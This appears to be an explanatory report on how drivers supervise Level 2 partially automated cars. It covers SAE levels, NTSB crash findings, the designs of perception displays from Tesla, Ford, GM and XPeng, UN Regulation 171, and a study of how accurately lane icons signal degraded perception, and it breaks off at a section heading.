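# Driver supervision of partially automated cars: displays of system perception, staged autonomy and overreliance

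## What must the driver of a partially automated car do?

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver supervises, which means watching the road and the system and correcting errors without waiting for a prompt. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise all work this way. The driver's feet, and sometimes hands, may have nothing to do for an hour, but the driver must still notice and brake if the car heads for a stopped lorry.

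People usually describe driving automation using J3016, a scale that SAE International, an association of engineers, has published since 2014. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person reasonably could. Partial automation is Level 2. Conditional automation, in which the driver may look away but must take over when asked, is Level 3.

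### Who does which part of the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) distinguishes levels of automation by dividing the work of driving into parts. One part is motion control, meaning steering and speed. Another is detecting and responding to objects and events, such as spotting a cyclist, recognising what the cyclist is about to do, and reacting. Fallback is the work that remains when the automation breaks down or the car leaves its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds and weather the maker designed the system for. The scheme does not cover choosing the destination.

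| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
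| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The Level 2 row is a simplification, because a Level 2 car must detect some objects to follow the vehicle in front. But it detects and responds to only some of them, and the driver cannot tell in advance which ones it will miss, so the driver has to watch for all of them. The driver must also judge whether the road is suitable for the system. At Level 3, the system itself must ensure that it runs only within its operating conditions.

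SAE International rewrote its short descriptions of the levels of driving automation in September 2026 to make the differences easier to understand. The 2026 edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". It describes Level 3 as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.

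### The maker chooses the level

A system's SAE level describes how its manufacturer intends the person and the system to share the work, not how skilled the system is. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, though a Level 3 system that works on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 stays Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

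A car that handles city streets can be Level 2. Tesla argues this in *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla says the system obeys traffic controls, negotiates roundabouts and turns at intersections, and is Level 2 because Tesla designed it for a driver who supervises throughout. Tesla reads J3016 correctly, but a buyer can learn from the level only who must watch the road, not how often the car will make mistakes.

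Phil Koopman, who writes on automated vehicle safety, argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between a supervised car and a driverless one, and that drivers who overestimate the automation may not see why they must keep paying attention. The label "Level 2+" blurs that line further. The chair of the J3016 committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that no such level exists and that there are no levels in between.

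SAE defines technical roles, while legislatures decide who is liable for a crash. Huang (2026) reports in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that the Chinese government is inclined to make the automaker liable while a Level 3 system is active. The driver of a Level 2 car has no such relief from liability.

### Hands-free is not eyes-off

Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode, and both are Level 2, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E that the NTSB examined, the hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph on any type of road where the car can find lane markings. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph, and only on certain mapped highways with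 entrance and exit ramps. The driver must watch the road in both modes, so a cabin camera checks the driver's gaze in both.

Eyes-off driving begins at Level 3. Even at that level, the person in the driver's seat must remain able to respond, so falling asleep is a misuse of the car.

### Takeover requests and silent failures

A Level 3 driver can look away because the system will issue a takeover request, a warning that the driver must take control. In SAE International's example, a radar sensor fails, and the system issues the request, slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. The driver need only be receptive to the request, as someone can hear a telephone ring without watching it. The driver must also respond to a burst tyre, whether or not the system issues a request. Responding well still takes some competence. In *How should drivers' use of Automated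 Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues gave eight professional driving assessors takeover requests in real traffic jams to help licensing bodies work out how to test that competence.

Level 2 comes with no such guarantee. Some faults trigger a warning, but the system may switch off at the same moment, so the driver must act at once. Silent failures, which are errors that come with no warning, are harder to handle.

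For example, the NTSB reports that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, not to slow for a stationary vehicle above 65 mph. A stationary vehicle here means one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard for an overpass endangers the traffic behind. As a result, the cruise control holds its speed even when a car really is stopped in the lane. Collision warning and automatic emergency braking are separate systems and may still act, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect its emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle under conditions such as high speed and darkness.

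Nothing has broken in this sequence. SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes lapses caused by a Level 2 system's design limits, so a self-check for faults would find none. The car can issue a takeover request only for a problem it has detected. For every other problem, the only safeguard is a driver who is already watching, so SAE, in J3016, expects drivers at this level not to wait for an alert.

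In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged failures of this kind in a driving simulator at Delft. Their 24 participants overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h while the automation helped to steer. In every automated run, the car took a path that crossed a motorcyclist's, as if it had not detected the rider. The car gave no sound or message, and the two would collide unless the driver steered. The set-up reproduces the Level 2 task faithfully, except that the researchers had told participants to expect errors and one occurred within two minutes in each automated run. On a real road, the automation may work for hours before it makes an error.

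### Awareness, trust and confusion over modes

To catch a silent failure, a driver needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it, and foreseeing what happens next. The NTSB investigated a crash on a San Antonio highway in February 2024 in which a Chevrolet swerved out of the centre lane ahead of a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode. An attentive driver would have perceived the swerve, understood that something was blocking the lane, and foreseen that the Ford would reach it within seconds. The Ford's driver neither braked nor steered, and the Ford struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

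Calibrated trust rises and falls with what the system can actually do in the current situation. A Mach-E driver with calibrated trust would relax a little while following moving traffic, but pay closer attention if the vehicle ahead pulled out at 70 mph and revealed a stationary vehicle farther down the lane. To do this, the driver would have to know that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles. The owner's manual warns in general terms that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but the NTSB found that Ford did not specifically state this limit there.

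Overreliance means depending on a system beyond what it can do, and so failing to monitor it adequately. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver, whose attention was on the car's infotainment system, overrelied on the automation. Reliance is a behaviour and doesn't always match trust, which is an attitude. A driver who has little trust in the automation may still answer a text message while it steers.

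Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the car is in, and therefore about what the driver has to do. It can easily happen with BlueCruise. If a driver in hands-free mode uses the accelerator to go above 80 mph, the car switches to hands-required mode and the icon on the instrument panel changes. If the driver misses the change and keeps both hands in their lap, the first visual alert about the wheel appears after 15 seconds without steering input, by which time the car has travelled more than half a kilometre.

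Drivers can be more seriously confused when one car offers features at different levels, which J3016 expressly allows. For example, a driver might be reading email in a traffic jam under a Level 3 feature. When the jam clears, the car issues a takeover request, and the driver responds by switching on the Level 2 highway feature. Because the car still steers itself, the driver may go back to the email, even though the Level 2 feature requires the driver to watch the road.

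### A stopped car at 70 mph

A car at 70 mph travels about 63 metres during a two-second glance at a screen. Whether that matters depends on how much clear road the driver had ahead.

Suppose a stopped car becomes recognisable 150 metres ahead and the automation does not respond to it. Suppose also that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes firmly on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 70 metres.

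| Time | Driver who keeps watching | Driver who glances away for two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 150 m away, sees the stopped car | 150 m away, looks down at the screen |
| 1.5 s | 103 m away, starts to brake | 103 m away, still looking down |
| 2 s | 88 m away, braking | 87 m away, looks up |
| 3.5 s | 54 m away, down to 39 mph | 41 m away, starts to brake from 70 mph |
| 5.1 s | 36 m away, down to 14 mph | Hits the stopped car at 45 mph |
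| 6 s | Stops 33 m short | |

When the second driver looks up, the car is 2.8 seconds from impact at its current speed. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, which leaves 41 metres for braking, but the car needs 70 metres to stop.

The watchful driver stopped with only 33 metres to spare, so on these figures any glance of much more than one second ends in a collision, unless the driver can swerve. With a sight distance of 200 metres, the car would have stopped about 20 metres short of the obstacle even after the two-second glance, but darkness, a bend or a van in front can cut the sight distance to far less than 150 metres. The Mach-E's camera system counts a driver as distracted only after more than five continuous seconds of looking away. At 70 mph the car travels 156 metres in five seconds, so in this example it would have hit the obstacle before the first alert.

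### What is on sale in late 2026

George and colleagues note that most driving automation available to private buyers is Level 2. The glossary entry *level 2 automation* on the website Cars-data lists Tesla's Autopilot and the consumer version of Full Self-Driving in that class, along with Super Cruise, BlueCruise and the equivalents from many European makers.

Carmakers ask for much the same thing. Tesla expects drivers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to monitor their surroundings at all times and be ready to intervene. If a driver is inattentive, the car escalates its warnings and eventually slows to a stop. Ford's BlueCruise is hands-free, but Ford tells owners in the Mach-E manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times.

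## What does the car show the driver about what it perceives?

A driver supervising a partially automated car can watch both the road and the car's displays. A perception display is any indicator or picture that shows what the system has detected, from a car symbol on the instrument panel to a moving drawing of the whole street. The driver's job is to catch the system's mistakes, so a display helps to the extent that it makes those mistakes visible.

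### From a lane icon to the windscreen

The simplest displays are lane and lead-vehicle icons. Two lines light up when the camera has found the lane markings, and a car symbol lights up when the cruise control has selected a vehicle to follow. When the car symbol goes dark, the driver learns only that the system is not following a vehicle. The lane may be empty, or the system may have failed to recognise what is in it. In the San Antonio crash, a lead-vehicle icon could have gone dark when the Chevrolet swerved around the stopped Honda, just as it would have if the road ahead had been clear.

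Mode indicators show the driver whether the system is on and what the driver has to do. Carmakers use colour, text and symbols, and General Motors also uses a light on the steering wheel. These indicators help prevent mode confusion, but they give no information about particular objects.

A rendered scene shows a model of the car, usually from above and behind, surrounded by the road users that the system has detected. If a cyclist is on the road but not on the screen, the driver has a reason to be wary. The driver has to look away from the road to compare the two.

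A planned-path display shows the path the system has planned for the next few seconds, which a picture of the surrounding objects leaves out. In the Delft simulator study by George and colleagues, the automation steered across a motorcyclist's path without warning. A driver looking at a planned-path line could have seen the conflict before the car reached it.

Windscreen overlays project markings that appear to lie on the road. Volkswagen has offered one in its ID electric cars since 2020. The driver can compare a marking with the real vehicle behind it without looking down, but the projection has to line up with the driver's eyes. A one-degree error puts the marking almost 90 centimetres, or about a quarter of a lane's width, to one side of a vehicle 50 metres ahead. Overlays also have to stay sparse because every marking hides part of the road from the driver.

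### From camera image to screen

Suppose a cyclist towing a child trailer is 60 metres ahead at dusk. The scores below are invented, but the sequence is typical of systems that build a list of objects and plan from it.

The first step is detection, in which a neural network marks the regions of the camera image likely to contain an object. It gives the bicycle a confidence score of 0.8 and the trailer 0.4, but the driver normally sees neither number.

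The network then classifies the first region by assigning a probability to each category it has learned, in this case 55% for cyclist, 30% for pedestrian and 15% for motorcyclist. The screen shows a cyclist, just as it would if the probability for cyclist were 99%.

The list of categories limits what the car can detect. 42HOW's *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network explained* (2022) describes detectors that fit a fixed rectangle to each category of object. These detectors can miss an obstacle that hangs above the road and have trouble with anything that was not in the training data.

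Tracking then links the detections in successive images into one moving object. If the car covers 17 metres in a second and the gap to the cyclist shrinks from 60 metres to 48, the cyclist has moved 5 metres, a speed of 5 metres per second. The system can use this to predict where the cyclist will be next. It may estimate a 20% chance that the cyclist will pull out around a parked van. If the display shows only present positions, the driver can't see that forecast, although the car may already be slowing because of it.

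The fourth step is a confidence threshold, a score below which the software discards a candidate. At a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the bicycle and discards the trailer. At 0.3 it keeps the trailer too, but also more shadows and reflections that the network has mistaken for objects. *MP3* (Casas, 2021), a paper on driving without detailed maps, warns that thresholding can remove a whole lane in the worst case. Thresholding also makes it hard for the planning software to allow for uncertainty. Waabi, a company that develops self-driving lorries, similarly criticises systems that plan from detected objects because cutting off the confidence scores throws information away.

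An object may count as detected for one of a car's functions but not for another, because the functions can require different evidence. The NTSB reports that the Mach-E's forward collision warning can sound on radar evidence alone if the object is moving, while automatic emergency braking needs high confidence from radar and camera combined.

Finally, the maker chooses what to draw, from a graphics library with far fewer shapes than a street contains. Cristovao (2022), in *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a catalogue on an enthusiast site, found that Tesla's screen used the same traffic cone image for cones, construction barrels and sometimes mailboxes. It drew every traffic signal with three lamps, even when the real one had a different number. Tesla's cars also reacted to speed bumps for several software versions before the screen showed any.

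The driver therefore cannot work back from the picture to what the software has done:

| What happened in the software | What the screen shows | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| It did not detect the object | Empty road | Drive on |
| It scored the object below the threshold | Empty road | Drive on, unless another function accepts weaker evidence |
| It detected the object but has no drawing for it | Empty road | Brake or steer around it |
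| It detected and drew the object, but a design rule rules out a response | The object | Drive on |

Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles belongs in the last row. If a screen showed such a vehicle, the driver might reasonably expect the car to brake for it.

The reasons for a manoeuvre are even harder to show. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, contrasts the company's "end-to-end" network with rivals' separate stages for perception, planning and control. Waabi notes that going directly from sensor data to a plan loses less information but makes the system harder to interpret. A car with an end-to-end network can still display pedestrians and vehicles, but its planner may not have used those detected objects, so the display may not explain the plan.

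Occupancy networks let a car avoid objects it cannot classify. They divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate which ones are filled, whatever fills them. According to 42HOW, Elluswamy presented Tesla's version at a computer vision conference in 2022. The carmaker still has to decide how to show unclassified objects on the driver's display.

### Tesla's screen since 2015

Tesla released its Autopilot software in October 2015. ITS International's *Your Tesla Autopilot has arrived* (2015) reports that Tesla intended the accompanying display to give drivers access to the information the car was acting on. The early display showed little of that information. Cristovao writes that it first showed road markings and some vehicles, and that Tesla later added more vehicle types, pedestrians and cones. Tesla's *Instrument Panel* describes a display on older Model S cars that shows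 a live picture of the road "as detected by the Autopilot components" and zooms out when a vehicle enters the blind spot.

The largest change came on 10 July 2021 with version 9 of Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version of the city-street system. Elon Musk called the new view "mind of car" (Nedelea, 2021, *Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New 'Mind Of Car' Feature*). When the driver switched the system on, the view expanded across the instrument panel and pushed aside the apps on either side. On the Model 3 and Model Y, which have no separate instrument panel, it appeared on the driver's side of the central screen. In its release notes, Tesla said the change was meant to better support the system's capabilities and warned that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

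Over the next year Tesla added detail in small steps, which Cristovao lists by version:

- Version 10.4 drew speed bumps.
- Version 10.8 replaced a dotted path with a continuous blue line, dark where the car would accelerate and faded where it would stop.
- Version 10.10.2 stretched or shrank each vehicle model to match the size the system had calculated, so a short bus no longer looked like a long one.
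- Version 10.11 filled the lane with blue during a lane change.
- Version 10.69 showed how far the car would creep forward at a junction.
- Version 10.69.2 drew objects that the system could not identify.

The display of unidentified objects may be the most useful addition for a supervising driver. The screen drew them as a pile of debris, whatever their real shape, so the driver could see that the system had detected something in the road but had not identified it. This conveys uncertainty only crudely, since it covers only an object's identity, and only objects that the system has already detected.

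As the display became more detailed, it relied more on colour. In 2022 it showed the vehicle the car was following in dark grey, a vehicle in its planned path in blue, and a vehicle that required immediate action in red. The codes have changed. Before version 10.8, a teal dot on the path meant the car would keep moving, and a grey dot meant it would not accelerate. Chevrons in the lane meant the car was slowing because its lane was moving much faster than the lanes beside it. In the current manual, blue arrows in the lane mean the traffic ahead is slowing. An owner who learned the display in 2021 has had to relearn parts of it as software updates changed it.

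Drivers can now also choose the size of the picture. Update 2022.45.14 let them widen the view by dragging a bar, according to release notes reproduced by the enthusiast site Not a Tesla App. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter in Tesla's owner's manual for the Dutch-market Model 3, describes an option to fill the entire touchscreen with the view.

According to the US Model S edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the display now shows the roadway and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. Highlighted objects are the priorities that the system is "actively controlling for" at that moment. Highlighting is the closest the display comes to explaining the car's behaviour. If the car slows and a pedestrian is highlighted, the driver can connect the two, but can't tell whether the system expects the pedestrian to step out or to wait. On highways,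 the car also displays a message when it is taking an action such as a lane change.

The screen uses blue in several ways. In the Dutch edition, the steering-wheel icon is grey when the system is available and blue when it is driving. According to Tesla's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a blue line marks the driving path. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla improves FSD v14 driving visualizations to indicate Autopilot in use* reports that version 14.1 added a blue glow to the on-screen model of the driver's car while the system is active.

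Both editions of the manual warn that the picture may not be a "holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, because the system uses camera data that the screen does not show. Tesla also tells drivers never to predict when or where the car will stop or continue through an intersection. The path line makes this advice harder to follow, because a driver who sees it run through a junction will naturally expect the car to continue.

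Recent updates have improved the graphics and added controls. The fan site TeslaMagz reports that the spring 2026 update gave European lorries their own models and brought a video-game graphics engine to newer Model 3 and Model Y cars. More realistic graphics make a lorry look more certain, though the system's confidence in its detection may be no higher. Drivers can now change the speed profile and arrival options from within the picture, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10*, a copy of Tesla's release notes.

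The update of 23 September 2026 added a count of the distance driven without an intervention, along with the driver's longest streak, according to Tessie's *2026.27.11 release notes & statistics*. After taking over, the driver can select a reason on the main screen, which Tesla says helps it to improve the system. The streak describes past trips and gives the driver no information about a junction ahead. The same notes list better handling of small animals and of objects that hang or lean into the car's path, but no change in how the screen displays them.

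### Ford, General Motors and XPeng

Ford's display in the 2022 Mach-E mainly shows the driver which mode is active. The instrument panel has one icon for hands-required BlueCruise and another for hands-free. When Ford announced the system in 2021, it said the panel would signal hands-free driving with text as well as blue lighting, so that colour-blind drivers could read it too.

The NTSB reports that the hands-free mode stays on only while the system can find lane markings on both sides, the car is centred between them and the driver is looking at the road ahead. The hands-free icon therefore shows the driver that the camera has found the lane, but not that the way ahead is clear.

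The icon also doesn't show which other safety systems are working. A driver can switch off automatic emergency braking after starting the car, and hands-free BlueCruise will still run. The same is true of Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Hands-free mode can also continue through a roadworks zone if the lanes stay open and wide enough. The NTSB has recommended that Ford require emergency braking in its new vehicles to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The icon would then also indicate that emergency braking is on.

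General Motors puts the main Super Cruise indicator on the upper rim of the steering wheel, where a driver watching the road can notice it without looking down. Steady green means the system is steering. Blue means the driver has temporarily taken over the steering and the system is waiting to resume. Flashing green means the driver should look at the road, and flashing red means the driver should take control at once. The driver can read these signals at a glance, but they do not show when the system has missed a particular object.

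The Chinese maker XPeng uses a display closer to Tesla's. It shows lanes, vehicles and other road users around a model of the car, in a view that XPeng and other Chinese makers call SR. This view gives the driver much more to check than Ford's icons or the Super Cruise light, but it takes longer to read. Each object still appears as a solid shape, with no indication of the system's confidence in the detection.

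### What UN Regulation 171 requires

In the United States, carmakers have had wide freedom over these choices. The NTSB found no federal guidelines for how they should implement partial automation. Europe and other places that apply United Nations vehicle rules share a standard, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It governs Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems", and took effect in September 2024.

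Its introduction says that a system shall provide enough information for the driver to supervise it. The detailed rules then list what the system must tell the driver:

- whether the system or feature is active or, where applicable, on stand-by;
- any manoeuvre under way;
- any specific action the driver needs to take;
- any relevant limit of the system's operating conditions that it has detected reaching, or detected ahead;
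- any failure it has detected;
- any manoeuvre it proposes for the driver to confirm or intends to start by itself.

The list does not include detected road users, so a car with clear mode indicators, messages and warnings could satisfy it without drawing any vehicles or pedestrians. Under the rules, messages should help the driver understand the system's capabilities and its "intended control outputs". This gives makers a reason to show a planned path but does not require them to.

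The requirements for speed limits are stricter. The system must continuously display the limit it has determined for the road. This compulsory display of the system's perception lets the driver spot an error easily by comparing the number with the roadside sign. When the limit changes, the car must also give a sound or vibration, although the driver may switch that signal off permanently.

Much of the list covers only what the system has "detected". The system must aim to detect the limits of its operating conditions and give the driver suitable notice as it approaches one. If it cannot detect a particular limit, the maker must document this and convince the approval authority that the car is safe anyway. The maker must also explain the system's limitations in free material for customers. None of this requires the car to display a warning when it passes a limit it cannot detect.

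The regulation also limits how long a driver may study the display. When the car checks where the driver is looking, the dashboard and instrument panel do not count as areas relevant to the driving task. A driver who looks at them to compare the rendered scene with the street is therefore treated as looking away from the road. Above 10 km/h, the car must tell the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking away.

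Drivers have more need to know what the car is about to do as systems begin to start manoeuvres without the driver's approval. The original 2024 text of UN R171 requires the system to inform the driver at least three seconds before such a manoeuvre, where possible. At 110 km/h the car covers about 92 metres in that time. The text left most other rules on these manoeuvres blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted a later set of amendments that made them possible.

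A UN working party endorsed a further set of rules in January 2026. They would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all types of road, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The Council objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Such a driver could miss both the hazard and the three-second notice.

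## How accurately does the display reflect what the system perceives?

A perception display can be wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by showing that the system has lost the lane when perception is working well, or give false reassurance by showing normal operation after perception has degraded.

A single false alarm briefly distracts the driver. If false alarms keep coming, drivers may ignore the indicator or switch the function off, and then they miss genuine warnings. False reassurance is more dangerous because the driver gets no signal just when the car is most likely to drift out of its lane, and may go on relying on the system until it is too late to correct the steering.

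As with the threshold for drawing objects, a stricter confidence threshold for lighting a lane icon means less false reassurance but more false alarms.

### Eleven hours of lane icons

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured both errors for the lane icon, one of the simplest perception displays. They studied lane keeping assist, which steers to help keep the car in its lane. Their data cover 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 models: eight from Toyota and its Lexus brand, four from Hyundai and one from Honda.

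Carmakers keep their perception software private, so outsiders can't see what the car's camera system perceived. Nor is there an agreed standard for when a worn or shadowed marking counts as visible. Yang and colleagues therefore compared three signals recorded at the same moment:

- the lane status that the car sends to its own display, either "detected" or "not detected";
- the confidence of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, which watched the same road through a separate camera on the windscreen;
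- the driver's steering, which they flagged when the driver turned the wheel unusually hard within the next three seconds.

A useful icon would show "not detected" more often when lane markings are harder to see. Hyundai's showed it in about 23% of seconds on faded markings and 14% on clear ones. Toyota's showed it less often on faded markings (21%) than on clear ones (31%). Openpilot's confidence was low in 13% of seconds on faded markings and 8% on clear ones.

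These percentages combine how often the icon goes dark with how long it stays dark. Ten outages of two seconds add up to the same share as one outage of 20 seconds, though a driver would experience them differently. Toyota's icon went dark about as often on faded markings as on clear ones, but seemed to recover faster on the faded ones. Hyundai's typical outage grew from 5 seconds on clear markings to 14 seconds on faded ones.

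The make and model of the car mattered more than road conditions in predicting a dark icon. Yang and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The vehicle model alone scored 0.73, and adding markings, lighting, traffic, speed and other conditions raised the score only to 0.80.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Yang and colleagues estimated error rates from the three signals with a latent-class model, a method from medical testing for judging several imperfect tests when no perfect test exists. The model assumes that in every second the markings are either hard to perceive ("degraded") or not. None of the signals reveals that state directly, but each is more likely to raise a flag in a degraded second.

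Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight patterns, and the researchers can count how often each occurs. The model has seven unknowns: the share of seconds that are degraded, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the three signals. Sensitivity is the share of degraded seconds that a signal flags, and specificity is the share of good seconds that it leaves unflagged.

The software starts with a guess for each of the seven values. It uses the guesses to calculate how likely each pattern is to come from a degraded second, then uses those probabilities to revise the guesses. It repeats these two steps until the values settle.

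The fitted values show how agreement between the signals is used in place of ground truth. In 1,000 seconds, about 14 are expected to have a dark icon, an uncertain openpilot and a driver steering hard, and nearly all of those seconds are degraded. About 138 are expected to have a dark icon with no flag from the other two signals, and only about nine of those are degraded.

These estimates assume that the signals err independently. That assumption cannot be tested with these data, because the shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100% and so provide only seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. The assumption is also doubtful, since low sun could blind both cameras at once. When Yang and colleagues included such shared errors in the model, the icon's estimated sensitivity fell from 0.47 to between 0.39 and 0.45.

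### What happens in 1,000 seconds

The model estimates that 13% of the seconds were degraded, and that the icon had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.84. In 1,000 seconds of such driving, that gives:

| | Icon shows "not detected" | Icon shows "detected" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings hard to perceive | 61 (correct warning) | 69 (false reassurance) | 130 |
| Markings perceivable | 139 (false alarm) | 731 (correct) | 870 |
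| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The icon stays lit for more than half of the seconds in which the system's perception is degraded, and when the icon is dark, perception is degraded less than a third of the time. A lit icon is right in 731 of 800 seconds, or 91%, but perception is good in 87% of all seconds, so the lit icon gives the driver very little extra information.

The 13% is high because the clips come from a collection of driving in which lane keeping is difficult. If only 2% of seconds were degraded on easier roads and the icon's error rates stayed the same, it would give about 9 correct warnings and 157 false alarms in 1,000 seconds. A driver who had learned to ignore the warnings would usually be right.

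The results differ widely between car makes. The next table gives the same calculation for each make and the share of low-confidence episodes that passed without a warning. An episode is a stretch of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stayed low.

| Per 1,000 seconds | Degraded | Correct warnings | False reassurance | False alarms | Episodes with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
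| Toyota and Lexus | 140 | 64 | 76 | 215 | 50% |
| Hyundai | 140 | 62 | 78 | 95 | 54% |
| Honda | 50 | 40 | 10 | 19 | 10% |

Honda's icon signaled degraded perception in about four-fifths of the seconds when it occurred, while Toyota's and Hyundai's did so in fewer than half. Honda's icon also raised the fewest false alarms, so its higher detection rate was not simply the result of darkening more readily. Yang and colleagues infer that other makers could report lost lanes more completely.

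The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the Honda figures come from a single model and little more than an hour of driving, on different and apparently easier roads. Honda's cars also broadcast a probability rather than a yes or no, and the researchers counted anything below 0.5 as "not detected". If the dashboard uses a different threshold, what the driver sees differs slightly from what the researchers recorded.

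When an icon responded to a low-confidence episode, it typically did so within a second. In the other episodes it never responded. A driver who suspects that the system has lost the lane therefore gains little by waiting for the icon to change.

### What follows a silent second

Yang and colleagues counted 216 "silent" seconds per hour of driving, in which the icon showed "detected" while openpilot's confidence was low. The driver was already steering in 78% of them, mostly through sharp turns at low speed, so the missing warning probably mattered little.

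In the remaining 22%, or 48 seconds per hour, the driver applied little force to the wheel. The researchers treat these as seconds when the driver had left the steering to the car. Nearly two-thirds of these seconds were on straight road, and the median speed was 36 km/h.

The car's position in the lane varied more after these seconds. Over the next three seconds, its standard deviation had a median of 12.2 cm, compared with 4.2 cm when the icon showed "detected" and openpilot's confidence was also high. Differences in speed, bends and vehicle model explain part of that gap. After adjusting for them, Yang and colleagues estimated the extra variation at 5.4 cm, or about 60%. The car moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46% of cases, compared with 6% in the comparison seconds.

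Some of this movement may be measurement error, because the position in the lane comes from openpilot's own reading of the lines, which gets noisier when its confidence is low. The difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be best, but this does not fully rule out measurement error because openpilot's confidence was low in those seconds too. The result also comes from only 500 seconds of driving, 55 of them on highways.

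Openpilot also strongly influences the accuracy estimates. When it alone flags a second, the fitted model gives a probability of about 85% that the second is degraded. A direct comparison without the model gives almost the same result, with the icon showing "not detected" in 45% of the seconds when openpilot's confidence was low. A silent second is therefore one in which another camera system had trouble and the car's icon stayed lit. In some of those seconds, the car's own camera may have detected the lane clearly.

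The study covers only lane keeping assist and includes no cars from Tesla, Ford or General Motors. Ford's hands-free mode also depends on finding lane markings, so its icon could be wrong in the same two ways, but the study's figures don't show how often it would be. Yang and colleagues suggest applying their method to the availability indicators for adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking.

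### When one network turns images into steering

A lane icon represents something the steering depends on, and the same is broadly true of a rendered scene in a car that plans from a list of detected objects. But a car with an end-to-end network like Tesla's may plan without using the objects shown on the screen.

Tesla's request for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) describes a neural network at the system's core. For more on the end-to-end approach, Tesla refers readers to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a conference talk by its head of AI software (Elluswamy, 2025). Elluswamy says that the network driving the car no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. Engineers can still prompt it to output objects, traffic lights, road edges or a three-dimensional map of occupied space, but he calls these outputs auxiliary and says "the only thing that actually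 matters in the car is the control actions".

Elluswamy's reason for the design is that a list of objects leaves out too much. In one clip he shows, chickens are crossing the road and the car waits for the last of them. In another, geese are standing still and the car backs up and goes around them. A list might read "birds, on road" in both cases, but the right response depends on what the birds are about to do.

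The display can mislead a supervising driver because the network that drives the car can branch. Its early layers turn images into features, which are long lists of numbers that summarise what is in view. One set of later layers uses these features to produce steering and acceleration, while another set, a decoder, can use them to draw the scene. The decoder might draw a cyclist ahead even though the steering layers have given the cyclist almost no weight and are responding to a parked van. The driver could not tell from the screen whether the car was about to make room for the cyclist.

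The display's decoder may correctly detect an object that the car will not act on, which would falsely reassure a driver who assumes that the car will respond. The decoder may also miss an object that the steering layers are already avoiding, and the driver may then take over unnecessarily.

In 2022 Cristovao wrote that Tesla kept its on-screen drawings closely tied to object detection so that drivers would understand what the car could see. With an end-to-end network, that link is no longer enough to give drivers this understanding. In a 2025 talk, Elluswamy presented the network's extra outputs as aids to debugging and safety checking, and did not discuss the driver's screen.

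### The case that shared features keep them linked

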